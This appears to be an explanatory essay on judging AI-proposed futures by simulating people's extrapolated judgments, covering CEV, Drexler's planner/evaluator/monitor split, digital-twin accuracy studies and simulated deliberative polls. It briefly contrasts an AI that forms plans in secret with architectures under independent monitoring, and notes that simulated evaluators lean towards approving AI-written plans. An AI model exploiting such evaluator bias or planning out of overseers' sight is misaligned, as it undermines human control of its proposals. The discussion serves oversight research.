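# Whose extrapolated judgment should count when evaluating worlds proposed by AI

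## What an evaluation by extrapolated judgment involves

Evaluation by extrapolated judgment is a proposed method for deciding whether a future recommended by an AI system would be good. Someone works out what particular people would think of that future if they knew more and had reflected longer, usually by simulating them, and then combines these opinions into one verdict. The method is meant to help if an AI system one day proposes a society so unlike the present that nobody could judge it well from experience. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, and it raises an old problem from democratic theory, which is who gets a say. No one has yet run such an evaluation on a real proposal.

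### Planning, evaluation and execution

The method assumes that judging a plan is a separate job from making one. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* separates these jobs, whereas much of the older discussion of AI risk imagined a single agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In Drexler's model, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems compare and criticise the plans. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler divides the tasks but doesn't claim that the capabilities must also be divided, so a single capable model could in principle fill every role. *Role Architectures*, a follow-up essay, adds that choosing among plans remains a human function, with AI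 systems supplying evaluation and explanation.

The planner is the system that produces the plans, and a reviewer is any person whose judgment, actual or simulated, helps to evaluate them. Human control of the evaluation depends on reviewers being able to tell a good plan from a bad one. They often can for Drexler's examples (building a factory, deploying a communication system, developing a drug), since people know roughly what a working factory looks like, for instance.

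Suppose that a planner, asked for a lasting end to disease and poverty, proposes moving every human mind out of its body and into software over thirty years. People would live in simulated surroundings of their own choosing, nobody would age or go hungry, and nobody would be allowed to stay behind. This is a proposed world, meaning a future state of society that the planner presents as the outcome of a plan, in enough detail for someone to judge it. Yudkowsky also includes compulsory uploading in a list of futures that would shock people today.

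Most reviewers would recoil from a plan to upload people by force, but it is unclear how much weight that reaction deserves. Reviewers do not know whether an uploaded mind feels anything, which determines whether the plan is a rescue or a mass killing. Few will have heard the best arguments about whether a copy of a person is that person. They also can't easily tell whether they are reacting to the compulsion, which may be a sound objection, or to the plan's strangeness, which probably isn't.

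Yudkowsky imagines an American of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, he writes, but even most of them would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Their horror would have misled them. But most people would presumably still want to prevent some of the futures on Yudkowsky's list after any amount of thought, and a reviewer working from present knowledge cannot reliably tell when horror is justified.

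### Extrapolation

Extrapolation is meant to make up for what the reviewer lacks by working out what a person would judge if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The result is that person's extrapolated judgment.

People often extrapolate each other's judgment in small ways. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. The helper finds lemonade but no orange juice, and brings the lemonade, assuming the friend would want it if they could see the shelves. The helper has taken a model of the friend's mind, changed one fact in it, and used it to predict what the friend would choose.

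Changing the facts is one of three ways to alter the model. The second is to have the person consider more arguments. In Arbital's example, someone set on revenge against the Capulets would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The third is to give the person more self-knowledge. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes the wish comes from kindness, might drop it after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear such shoes. Arbital includes some extra self-control in this third change and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a self should govern which others, so the step already involves a value judgment.

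An extrapolated reviewer of the upload world would know whatever there is to know about the consciousness of uploads, would have worked through the arguments about personal identity, and would understand where the disgust came from. In the lemonade example, by contrast, the friend in the kitchen differs from the extrapolated friend by a single fact, and can confirm the guess a moment later. Yudkowsky calls the difference between a person and their extrapolated self "distance". At short distance, the present person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after extended education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. A considered verdict on universal uploading is probably at medium distance or longer.

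Extrapolation can also fail to give a definite answer even for one person. Yudkowsky calls this failure "spread" when the outcome is random or unpredictable, and "muddle" when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they did not.

Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should extrapolate another person's judgment only a short distance. If a man has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, because people extrapolate each other unreliably and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine that can predict a mind far better than a friend can. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on whether users have authorised a system to bring their actions into line with their deeper goals or whether others define those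 goals for them. A simulated verdict that the actual reviewer would reject is hard to classify this way, because the reviewer may well have agreed to the simulation but is unlikely to have agreed to its answer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal built on extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what someone wants, which can differ from what they choose. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, published by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applies this idea to humankind. It proposes that a superintelligence should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed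 further together.

In Arbital's plainer statement of the proposal, the AI would do what currently existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. For example, it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object to that, but leave pizza toppings alone if people would never agree on them. Agreement depends on the strength of people's wishes as well as the number who hold them, so a simple majority does not settle it. Whether extrapolated people would agree about much is disputed.

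CEV was a proposal for what an autonomous superintelligence should do. Arbital advises against attempting it with the first advanced AI anyone builds, partly because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. Evaluating a proposed world is in one way a smaller task, because the simulated people only have to judge a proposal that already exists.

In another way, evaluating a proposed world is harder than CEV, because CEV can leave a question open where people disagree, whereas a proposed world settles many questions at once, and a verdict on the whole package covers the contested parts too. The upload world may end hunger, which nearly everybody wants, and ban staying behind, which many people would fight. Whoever sets up the evaluation must decide how to handle such cases. They could reject the package, send it back to the planner with instructions to leave the disputed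 points open, or let some people's approval override other people's objections.

### The five choices

Anyone who wants to run such an evaluation has to make five choices.

1. The extrapolation base, or "base" for short, is the set of people (or other beings) whose judgments the evaluation extrapolates and counts. It might consist of a few named reviewers, a sample of the public, everyone alive, or the future inhabitants of the proposed world.
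2. The weights fix how much each judgment matters. A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article shows how many claims are possible: equal weight for each living person, weight in proportion to present influence (the suggestion of a character who happens to be rich), equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and so on.
3. The extrapolation method covers what information about a person the simulation starts from, how far it goes in each of the three directions, and whether it extrapolates people singly or in each other's company.
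4. The question put to each simulated person matters more than it may seem. "Is this better than the present?", "Would you want to live there?" and "Is it too terrible to permit?" could draw three different answers from the same individual.
5. The combination rule turns the many judgments into one verdict.

In symbols:

V(W) = C(w₁, v₁(W), ..., wₙ, vₙ(W))

W is the proposed world, as described to the people judging it, and n is the number of people in the base. vᵢ(W) is person i's extrapolated judgment of W, which may be a yes or no, or a score. This term incorporates both the extrapolation method and the question. wᵢ is person i's weight, C is the combination rule, and V(W) is the resulting verdict.

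The verdict can change with C and the weights even when everyone's extrapolated scores stay the same. In an invented example, three people score the upload world on a scale from −10 to 10, and their extrapolated scores are 4, 3 and −9. A majority vote approves the plan by two to one. Adding the scores with equal weights gives −2, which rejects it. If the first two people each have double weight, the sum is 5 and the plan passes. Adding scores assumes that one person's 4 means as much as another's, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

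The notation treats each person's judgment as a separate quantity, but Yudkowsky insists that a model of humankind should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. People argue, imitate and shame each other into better behaviour, and he wants the simulation to include that. This makes v₁(W) depend on who else is in the base, so adding a person could change everyone else's conclusions as well as contributing one more. Each vᵢ(W) also involves weighing within a single mind, such as balancing liberty against safety under uncertainty about both. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this moral aggregation and distinguish it from social aggregation, which combines views across people and is the task of C.

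In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that designers cannot leave all these decisions to the AI. He groups them under three headings: standing (who is included), measurement (how their views are obtained) and aggregation (how the views are combined). He argues that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find, only many possible ones that depend on these decisions. A procedure can consider who belongs in it, but how it does so depends on who is included at the start. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that interested parties can manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation.

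The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related observation about CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014). As stated, the proposal has free parameters that someone must set before the procedure has any definite output. The base is one of them, because the word "humanity" leaves open which people are included.

Yudkowsky answers that the first version need only be satisfactory, because its main use is to ask people, suitably extrapolated, what procedure they would want. The system can then replace itself with that procedure. This makes the initial settings matter somewhat less, especially the details of the extrapolation method. It helps less with the choice of base, the set of people whose judgment is extrapolated, since the people the designers include at the start choose the replacement. Yudkowsky more or less grants this. He writes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and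 he allows that different starting definitions might lead to different, equally self-consistent results.

### What it means to count

"Counting" in an evaluation can mean having one's interests weighed, having one's judgment consulted, or holding a vote or a veto.

A being's interests count when its welfare affects the verdict, even if the being itself is never simulated. Arbital treats mammals this way. People who care about animals will consider animal suffering when they judge a world, but extrapolating what the animals themselves would want might produce preferences that those people would regret including. A being that has no say depends on others to care about its interests. Baum describes an autonomous car that learns its driving values from its occupants. If they prefer speed, the car will drive fast and pollute more, even though everyone else has an interest in clean air.

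Consulting a judgment means working it out and showing it to whoever decides. It may inform or embarrass them, but they remain free to decide otherwise. A vote is stronger because the judgment enters C with a positive weight and can change the result. A veto lets one party block a world whatever the others conclude. Arbital discusses a veto for the contributors, the people who build, fund or permit the AI project. Their extrapolated judgment could approve or reject the result of extrapolating everyone. They would judge only whether that result is too horrible to allow, and the extrapolation would leave out strategic thoughts about a better alternative. Yudkowsky discusses a "Last Judge", a single person who looks at the outcome and returns a 1 to approve it or a 0 to reject it. Neither the contributors nor the Last Judge could amend the proposal.

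These kinds of standing do not always go together. An infant's interests matter greatly on almost any view, but Yudkowsky suspects that extrapolating an infant's mind only on its own terms might not yield a wish to be rescued, as adults would define rescue. Under the Arbital scheme, contributors would have both a vote as living humans and a veto as sponsors. Someone who insists that the inhabitants of the upload world must count may mean only that their happiness matters, or may mean that they should be able to stop the plan. A good argument for the first claim does not necessarily settle the second.

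## Simulating named individual reviewers

The smallest group whose judgments an evaluation could use is a handful of named people, such as a panel of appointed experts, a few public officials, or the AI project's contributors. Suppose the evaluation of the upload plan depends on the extrapolated judgments of five such people.

### The case for and against a small panel

Much of the appeal is practical. Researchers can interview five people for weeks and study how they decided earlier cases, which nobody could do for a whole population. Named reviewers are also accountable. A court or a journalist can ask a health official why her simulation approved the ban on staying behind, and whoever appointed her can dismiss her. She can also examine the simulation's reasons and disown the verdict if they seem foreign to her, which people who do not exist yet can't do.

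Experts know more than most people, but extrapolation weakens that argument for choosing them. A neuroscientist's knowledge of consciousness can go into a briefing that every simulated person receives. After that, she differs from the others mainly in her values, which training in neuroscience doesn't obviously improve. Experts also have practice in weighing evidence, which a briefing may not pass on, but that seems to me a better reason to have them prepare the briefing than to give them all the votes.

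Contributors have a different claim because they did the work, bear some responsibility for what follows, and could refuse to run a procedure that ignored them. This may justify letting them block a result, but it is a weak reason to count only them.

A small panel will also have narrow experience. Five professionals from rich countries may include nobody whose religion forbids leaving the body and nobody who has gone hungry, even though the upload plan would end hunger. Panel members may also have a stake in the outcome. A contributor who owns shares in the company that would run the simulated surroundings has a reason to approve them. Extrapolation need not remove that bias, since a selfish person who learns more may only get better at being selfish. Yudkowsky's condition that people become more who they wish to be doesn't help with selfish people who are content as they are.

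One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV in 2004 was to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over its starting settings, but a panel of only five reviewers gives people a strong motive to fight over the seats. Bribing or threatening three reviewers could decide a majority vote. Someone who couldn't reach the reviewers might tamper with the records that engineers use to simulate them.

### Building and testing a digital twin

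The closest existing technology is the digital twin, a language model that answers questions as one identifiable person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

An AI voice interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, using a fixed script (with questions about the person's life story, for example) and adding follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also took a personality test, completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and played economic games for real money.

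The next step is conditioning, in which the researchers put one person's material into the model's prompt and instruct the model to imitate that person. This doesn't change the model, so the same model can imitate each person in turn. The alternative, fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters through further training, in this case on other participants' answers to the questions the twin will face.

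The researchers then ask the twin held-out questions, which the person has answered but whose answers were left out of the prompt. This is a valid test only if the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal those answers. Park and colleagues therefore compared every survey item with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and dropped 27 items that overlapped, leaving 150. The interviews still directly stated the answer to about one item in ten.

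Finally, the person answers the same questions again. People are not perfectly consistent, so a twin can't fairly be expected to match their first answers every time. After two weeks, participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The table compares the predictions with this benchmark.

| Basis of the prediction | Model | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | None | 59.3% |
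| Demographic details | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.3% |
| Interview | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, with fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% |
| The person's own retest | None | 79.5% |

The best result without fine-tuning is 92% of the retest figure, but always guessing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the individual, gets 59.3%. The twin closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. This is a real gain, and demographic details alone produce hardly any of it. An often-quoted figure of 85% of retest accuracy comes from the paper's first version, which used GPT-4o. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-4o by roughly four percentage points on the survey.

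The twins did worse at predicting choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the fullest information were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people played the games again, their own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. An interview may record someone's principles without showing how they behave when following those principles costs money. Several of the researchers founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

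The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that weeks of interviews would do much better than two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Combining a survey with an interview did beat using either alone, so adding a different kind of material may help more than adding more of the same kind.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) followed similar steps using only questionnaires. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, covering personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They held out 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biased reasoning, and had the participants repeat them later. Simulated twins of the participants, running on GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.72% on these tasks, which the paper reports as 87.67% of the participants' own retest accuracy. But the scoring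 gave partial credit for near misses, and random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of the retest figure. On this measure, the twins closed a little over half the gap between random guessing and the participants' retest accuracy.

Many of the twins' errors were in the same direction. In one task, participants could accept a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused it, but only 4% of their twins did. In a task about betting on probabilities, every twin chose the best strategy, but only about 30% of participants did.

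In an evaluation by extrapolated judgment, this error is easy to mistake for the result of longer thought. A twin may give a better answer than its original because of the language model's general training, not because that person's own thinking would lead there. Someone might refuse the vaccine even after years of reflection because she believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If her twin accepts it, that does not show that she would change her mind.

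### Accuracy and individual judgment

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the hardest test of these twins. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. Twins built with GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with 14 demographic details, so hundreds of further answers from each person added almost nothing to accuracy. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.197. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the results overall, and the best setting reached a correlation of only 0.232.

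Accuracy and correlation measure different things. Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length. Correlation measures whether people who give higher scores than others have twins that do the same. In an invented example, four reviewers rate the upload world from 1 to 7, and two teams each build a set of twins.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
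|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | | |
| First team's twins | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 83% | 0 |
| Second team's twins | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 83% | 1 |

Every twin's rating is off by one point on a six-point range, so both teams score 83%. If a rating of 5 or more counts as approval, Dev is the only reviewer who objects. The first team's twins give the correct total of three approvals to one, but the wrong person objects. If Dev is the panel's only specialist in the failure of large computer systems, the evaluation has lost its most important objection. The second team's twins put the reviewers in the right order, but their ratings are all too low, and the plan fails by three to one. A simulation of named people needs to get both the order of the reviewers and the level of their ratings right.

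When most people answer alike, a twin can achieve high accuracy by always giving a typical answer. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested behaved much like this. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. That might be acceptable in polling, but on a panel of five it would mean replacing five people with slightly different copies of one language model.

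The model's own leanings would then matter a good deal. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. They tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. This bias is especially awkward when the twins are judging plans written by an AI system.

The results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their twins with both interview and survey data matched the actual person on 73% of survey answers and a generic simulation on 64%, so personal information pulled them away from the model's default. On questions with ordered answers, they estimate a correlation of 0.64 between the twins' and the participants' underlying attitudes, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. The 0.64 is not directly comparable with the other study's average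 of 0.20, which is based on recorded answers. The questions also differ. Those in the General Social Survey are about religion, politics and family, which people tend to cover when they tell their life story, while the other study used many new tasks. A verdict on universal uploading is probably more like a new task.

A correlation across people can't be calculated for a single reviewer, so the useful measure would be how well the twin predicts the reviewer's preferences across many proposals. A generic model could also do well by predicting which proposals almost everyone likes, so the test should report how much better the twin does than a model given no information about her.

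Reviewers with unusual opinions are especially hard to simulate. Peng and colleagues found that simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. That favours the typical expert, although Park and colleagues found that fuller information about each person narrowed the gaps by education and income. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used Dutch survey panel members' earlier answers to predict what the same people said from 2023 onwards. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the main set of questions. The best combination of personal data and model, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched 53.6%. Predictions were worst for subjective questions and for people with rare patterns of answers. A good panel would include a few such people because they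 notice what others miss.

### The missing retest

An organiser can ask five living reviewers what they think today, so a twin of one of them is worth having mainly for her extrapolated judgment, which she can't supply herself. The accuracy figures compare simulated present answers with real ones, and the retest measures how steady a person's opinions are over a short period in which nobody tries to change them, so neither measures extrapolated judgment.

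Predicting how someone's views will change over time is different from predicting what they would conclude after reflection. The Dutch data include later opinions, and the people in the panel had presumably gained some experience and knowledge in between. But nobody gave them better information or presented them with the best opposing arguments, and a changed answer may reflect a new job or a passing mood.

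A twin that perfectly reproduced the official's present answers would also reproduce her ignorance about whether uploads are conscious. Extrapolation is meant to depart from those answers, but researchers have no later answer from the official to compare the result with. They could call any difference a discovery about her considered view or a modelling error, and tests against her present answers can't show which it is.

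Researchers could partly test such a simulation by recording a reviewer's opinion of an unfamiliar proposal, having her simulated twin predict what she will think after a month of study, and then letting her study it for that long. They could include arguments against her first view and check whether the twin predicted which ones would persuade her. The prediction would need to be more accurate than both the guess that she won't change her mind and the guess that she will move towards the expert consensus. Success would support extrapolation over a month, but it would be weaker evidence about a simulated century, where small errors can accumulate and no living person can check the result.

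Even a perfect simulation might not produce a single answer. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) argues that over long periods a copy of a person should match the range of ways they might respond, because the person could also have developed in more than one way. On this view, researchers need to predict a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the official would come to accept compulsory uploading. A real person who reflected for thirty years would provide only one outcome, which could not show whether 70% was right. Getting the same answer every time the twin is run would not show that the person would always reach it, since a model can be more consistent than its subject. The Opus 5.5 twins repeated their own answers far more reliably than the participants did.

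The living reviewer can inspect her own simulation, which is one of the main advantages of a named panel. She should catch crude mistakes, such as a simulation that has the wrong religion or omits a principle she has defended for decades. Inspection is most reliable for short extrapolations, where a simulation is least needed. At what Yudkowsky calls long distance, she would probably reject the conclusion whether or not the simulation was right.

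Approval is not very strong evidence either, because people may accept a twin that sounds right. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the chatbot and the real person about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof. They identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing, though a larger study might show that they could tell the two apart. The chats lasted at most ten minutes and tested style, personality and biography. A simulated official could likewise convince her colleagues and still reach a verdict on uploading that the real official never would.

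### Objections to ideal advisers

Philosophers have debated a similar procedure for decades as a theory of what is good for a person. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that someone's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. An extrapolated reviewer has much the same advisory role as this better-informed self, but advises on a whole society. Objections to the theory therefore also apply to extrapolated reviewers, even if engineers solve every measurement problem.

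David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether one adviser could know enough to compare two lives fairly. She would need to know what each is like, and Sobel argues that a description can't convey all of that, so she would have to experience them. If she lived them in sequence, the first would change how the second felt, and some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. If the official arrived in the upload world with fifty years of her own memories, she could not learn what it is like to grow up there without ever having had a body. Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia before each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubts that she would then be fit to compare the lives.

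One answer is that a reviewer needs much less than full information. She has to compare some ways of living under the plan with some ways of living without it, and people already make rough comparisons of this kind. A woman who emigrated at thirty can tell her sister something useful about life in both countries, even though her childhood in the first affected how she saw the second. Engineers could also run several simulations of the official, let each experience a different life, and have them report to one another, so that no single mind would have to hold every experience. But the simulations might disagree, and engineers would then need a rule for combining their judgments into the official's extrapolated judgment, the single vᵢ(W) in the formula.

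Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that full information would also change the person who receives it. Understanding a life from the inside requires the feelings and sensitivities of someone who lives it, and a person who acquires these may stop caring about what mattered to her before. A simulated official who approves the plan after two hundred years as an upload may by then regard a body as a curiosity. Her approval is good evidence that uploads can come to like being uploads, but the real official on the panel can reasonably ask why it should count as her own opinion. In Sobel's harsher version of the worry, a vastly better-informed self might look on her original's life as we would look on life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the original would be better off dead.

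Railton's wording partly addresses this. The adviser says what she would want her less informed self to want, so she has to take into account that the official still has a body and is attached to it. This keeps the question about the official's life. But Rosati doubts that the adviser would still value that life as the official does, and Railton's wording doesn't ensure that she would.

A more promising reply is to build the official's own standards into the method. She could say in advance which changes she would trust, such as learning facts or hearing both sides, and which she would not, such as any experience that removes her attachment to her family. The simulation could then proceed in small steps, with each version of her deciding whether to accept the next. I think this is the best available answer for a named reviewer, partly because she is there to set the conditions. But even if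 each version accepts the next, the first might not approve of the last, and taking the steps in a different order might produce a different final version. She could limit the drift by stopping at the last version whose reasons she can still follow and accept, but that version may not have changed enough to judge a plan as strange as universal uploading.

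## Simulating a representative public

The conditions that a named reviewer sets on her own simulation protect her, but not the people outside the panel who would have to live with the result. A representative public is a sample of people that mirrors a whole population. Organisers usually divide the population by characteristics such as age, sex and region, then draw people at random from each group in rough proportion to its size. Several hundred people would probably include the kinds of experience that a panel of five could miss, and bribing three of them would rarely change the outcome.

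An ordinary opinion poll records what people think today, even if they have never considered the question. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give its members information and the main arguments on each side, let them discuss the question in small groups, and then survey them again. The final answers estimate what the whole population would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn about and discuss the question. This method extrapolates public judgment a short way using real people, and it produces the later, better-informed answers that tests of digital twins lack.

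The drawback is that deliberation is slow and hard to scale. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) describes a trade-off in which small deliberating groups have well-informed exchanges but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies also take a lot of participants' time. A panel judging the upload plan might need months to understand the arguments about consciousness and personal identity, and a planner could write new plans much faster than anyone could convene new panels. A sufficiently accurate simulated public would remove that limit.

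### Sampling error

A real panel's answers can differ from the population's because of who happened to be on the panel. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel had 471 members, and after a three-day session, 59.2% of those who chose a side wanted construction to resume. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses this poll to test simulated deliberation.

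For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of the sample that gives a particular answer and n is the sample size. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if organisers drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the population's true share. For the Korean panel, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.592 × 0.408 / 471), or about 4.4 percentage points. A few members stayed undecided, which makes almost no difference. The interval runs from roughly 55% to 64%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the majority for resuming construction.

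The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 471 people would represent a continent nearly as precisely as a city. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is also much wider for small groups. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about 24 members on this panel, so the margin for their answers would be about 20 points.

The formula covers only the luck of the draw. People willing to give up three days for a discussion may differ from those who decline, and a slanted briefing could push everyone in the same direction. A simulation has another source of error, because the model may predict people's answers wrongly. If b is the average amount by which the model's answers are too high or too low, then:

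expected squared error = b² + p(1 − p) / n

Suppose that 40% of the public would approve the upload plan after careful thought, but a model's favourable view of technology raises the simulated figure to 60%, so that b is 20 points. The typical error is 20.06 points with 1,000 independently simulated people and 20.00 points with 100,000. The extra people shrink only the second term, which was already small, but they cut the reported margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, which makes the wrong answer look more precise.

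### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed using language models to simulate a deliberating public in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). He was concerned with questions chatbots already faced, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Technology companies mostly settled these questions themselves. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of millions of questions. Leike estimated that a language model of the time could simulate dozens of hours of deliberation for a dollar.

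His procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers collect value questions, meaning questions on which reasonable people could disagree even with the same information. They leave out purely factual and mathematical ones.
2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. AI assistants gather information, explain it and suggest compromises, so that people can concentrate on the value judgments.
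3. They train a language model on the recordings to imitate each participant, using that person's written background as part of the input.
4. For a new question, several copies of the model, each with a different background, hold a simulated discussion. A combination rule then turns the result into one answer.

Leike considers several ways to check the model. Participants could rate how well it represents their values and their way of deliberating. The most relevant check compares a simulated panel's decision with a real panel's, but it is also the most expensive because it requires running the real panel. He wants such checks to continue after training, which requires some of the simulated backgrounds to belong to real people who can deliberate on the same question.

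The simulated panel would supplement human decisions, and Leike says important decisions should always involve people. In his example, a ChatGPT user who objects to an answer presses a button, and a simulated panel deliberates on whether the answer was appropriate. The user can read the discussion or join it. If the panel disagrees with ChatGPT, people can review the case and use it in further training.

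Leike presents the proposal as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but the model learns only how people deliberate now. If their values change, researchers have to record new deliberations and train it again, so moral progress would happen no faster than it does among humans. Leike would eventually like the simulated people to be cleverer and better informed, but he thinks this is difficult because real people's values tend to change as they become more educated. He also expects worse results on rare opinions and on questions unlike those in the training data. Questions about the upload plan would be very unlike them, because recordings of people discussing how a chatbot should behave contain little about how they would respond to losing their bodies.

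### Survey answers from simulated Koreans

A simulated public should begin deliberating with roughly the same opinions as the real public. Jang and colleagues tested this with 640 persona agents, which are language models instructed to answer as people with given characteristics. Each agent's profile described an invented Korean and included a short life story. There were four profiles for every combination of sex, age band, education level and region. On each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and South Korea's low birth rate, the agents chose between two positions. The table shows the share of agents that chose the first position when the model was GPT-6-sol, the main one in the study.

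| First position and its alternative | Simulated | Real survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties for environmental damage before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Adapting to climate change before changing energy sources | 97% | 70% |
| Renewable energy technology before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
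| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 79% | 58% |
| Tax benefits for families before cash payments | 11% | 56% |
| Easier housing loans before special access to new housing | 98% | 53% |

Real Koreans were fairly divided on most of these questions, but on six of them at least 88% of the personas chose the same position. Across demographic groups, the simulated and real shares differed by 29 percentage points on average.

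A simulation with the wrong totals might still show which groups are more likely to object. The researchers therefore looked at 110 cases in which one group of real respondents favoured a position more than another group did. The personas differed in the same direction in 49 cases, in the opposite direction in 51, and not at all in 10, which is no better than chance. Some of the real differences were small and may have been sampling noise, but the personas did worse on the 39 differences above five points, matching the direction of 14 and reversing 19. For example, 71% of college-educated respondents wanted to put climate adaptation first, compared with 50% of those who had left education by the end of middle school. Among the personas, 96% of the college-educated group and 100% of the less educated group did.

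The simulation also understated differences within groups. On the original questionnaire, people picked their first and second choices from a longer list. Two real respondents of the same sex, age band, education level and region picked the same pair 4 to 8% of the time, while two personas matched on those characteristics did so 46 to 47% of the time. Correcting each group's average would not restore this variety. In a simulated panel on the upload plan, every older woman from a rural area might raise the same religious objection. The other panelists would then not hear the reasons of an older rural woman who wants to leave her body because of a painful illness.

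Leike had warned that demographic details reveal too little about people's opinions, so he wanted people to describe their own backgrounds. Jang and colleagues found that adding age, sex, education and region to the prompt reduced the average error per question from 41 points to 30, but adding the life stories left it at 31. However, those stories were about invented people and weren't written to explain political views. Interviews with real people improved the digital twins discussed earlier, so the Korean result doesn't rule out Leike's approach.

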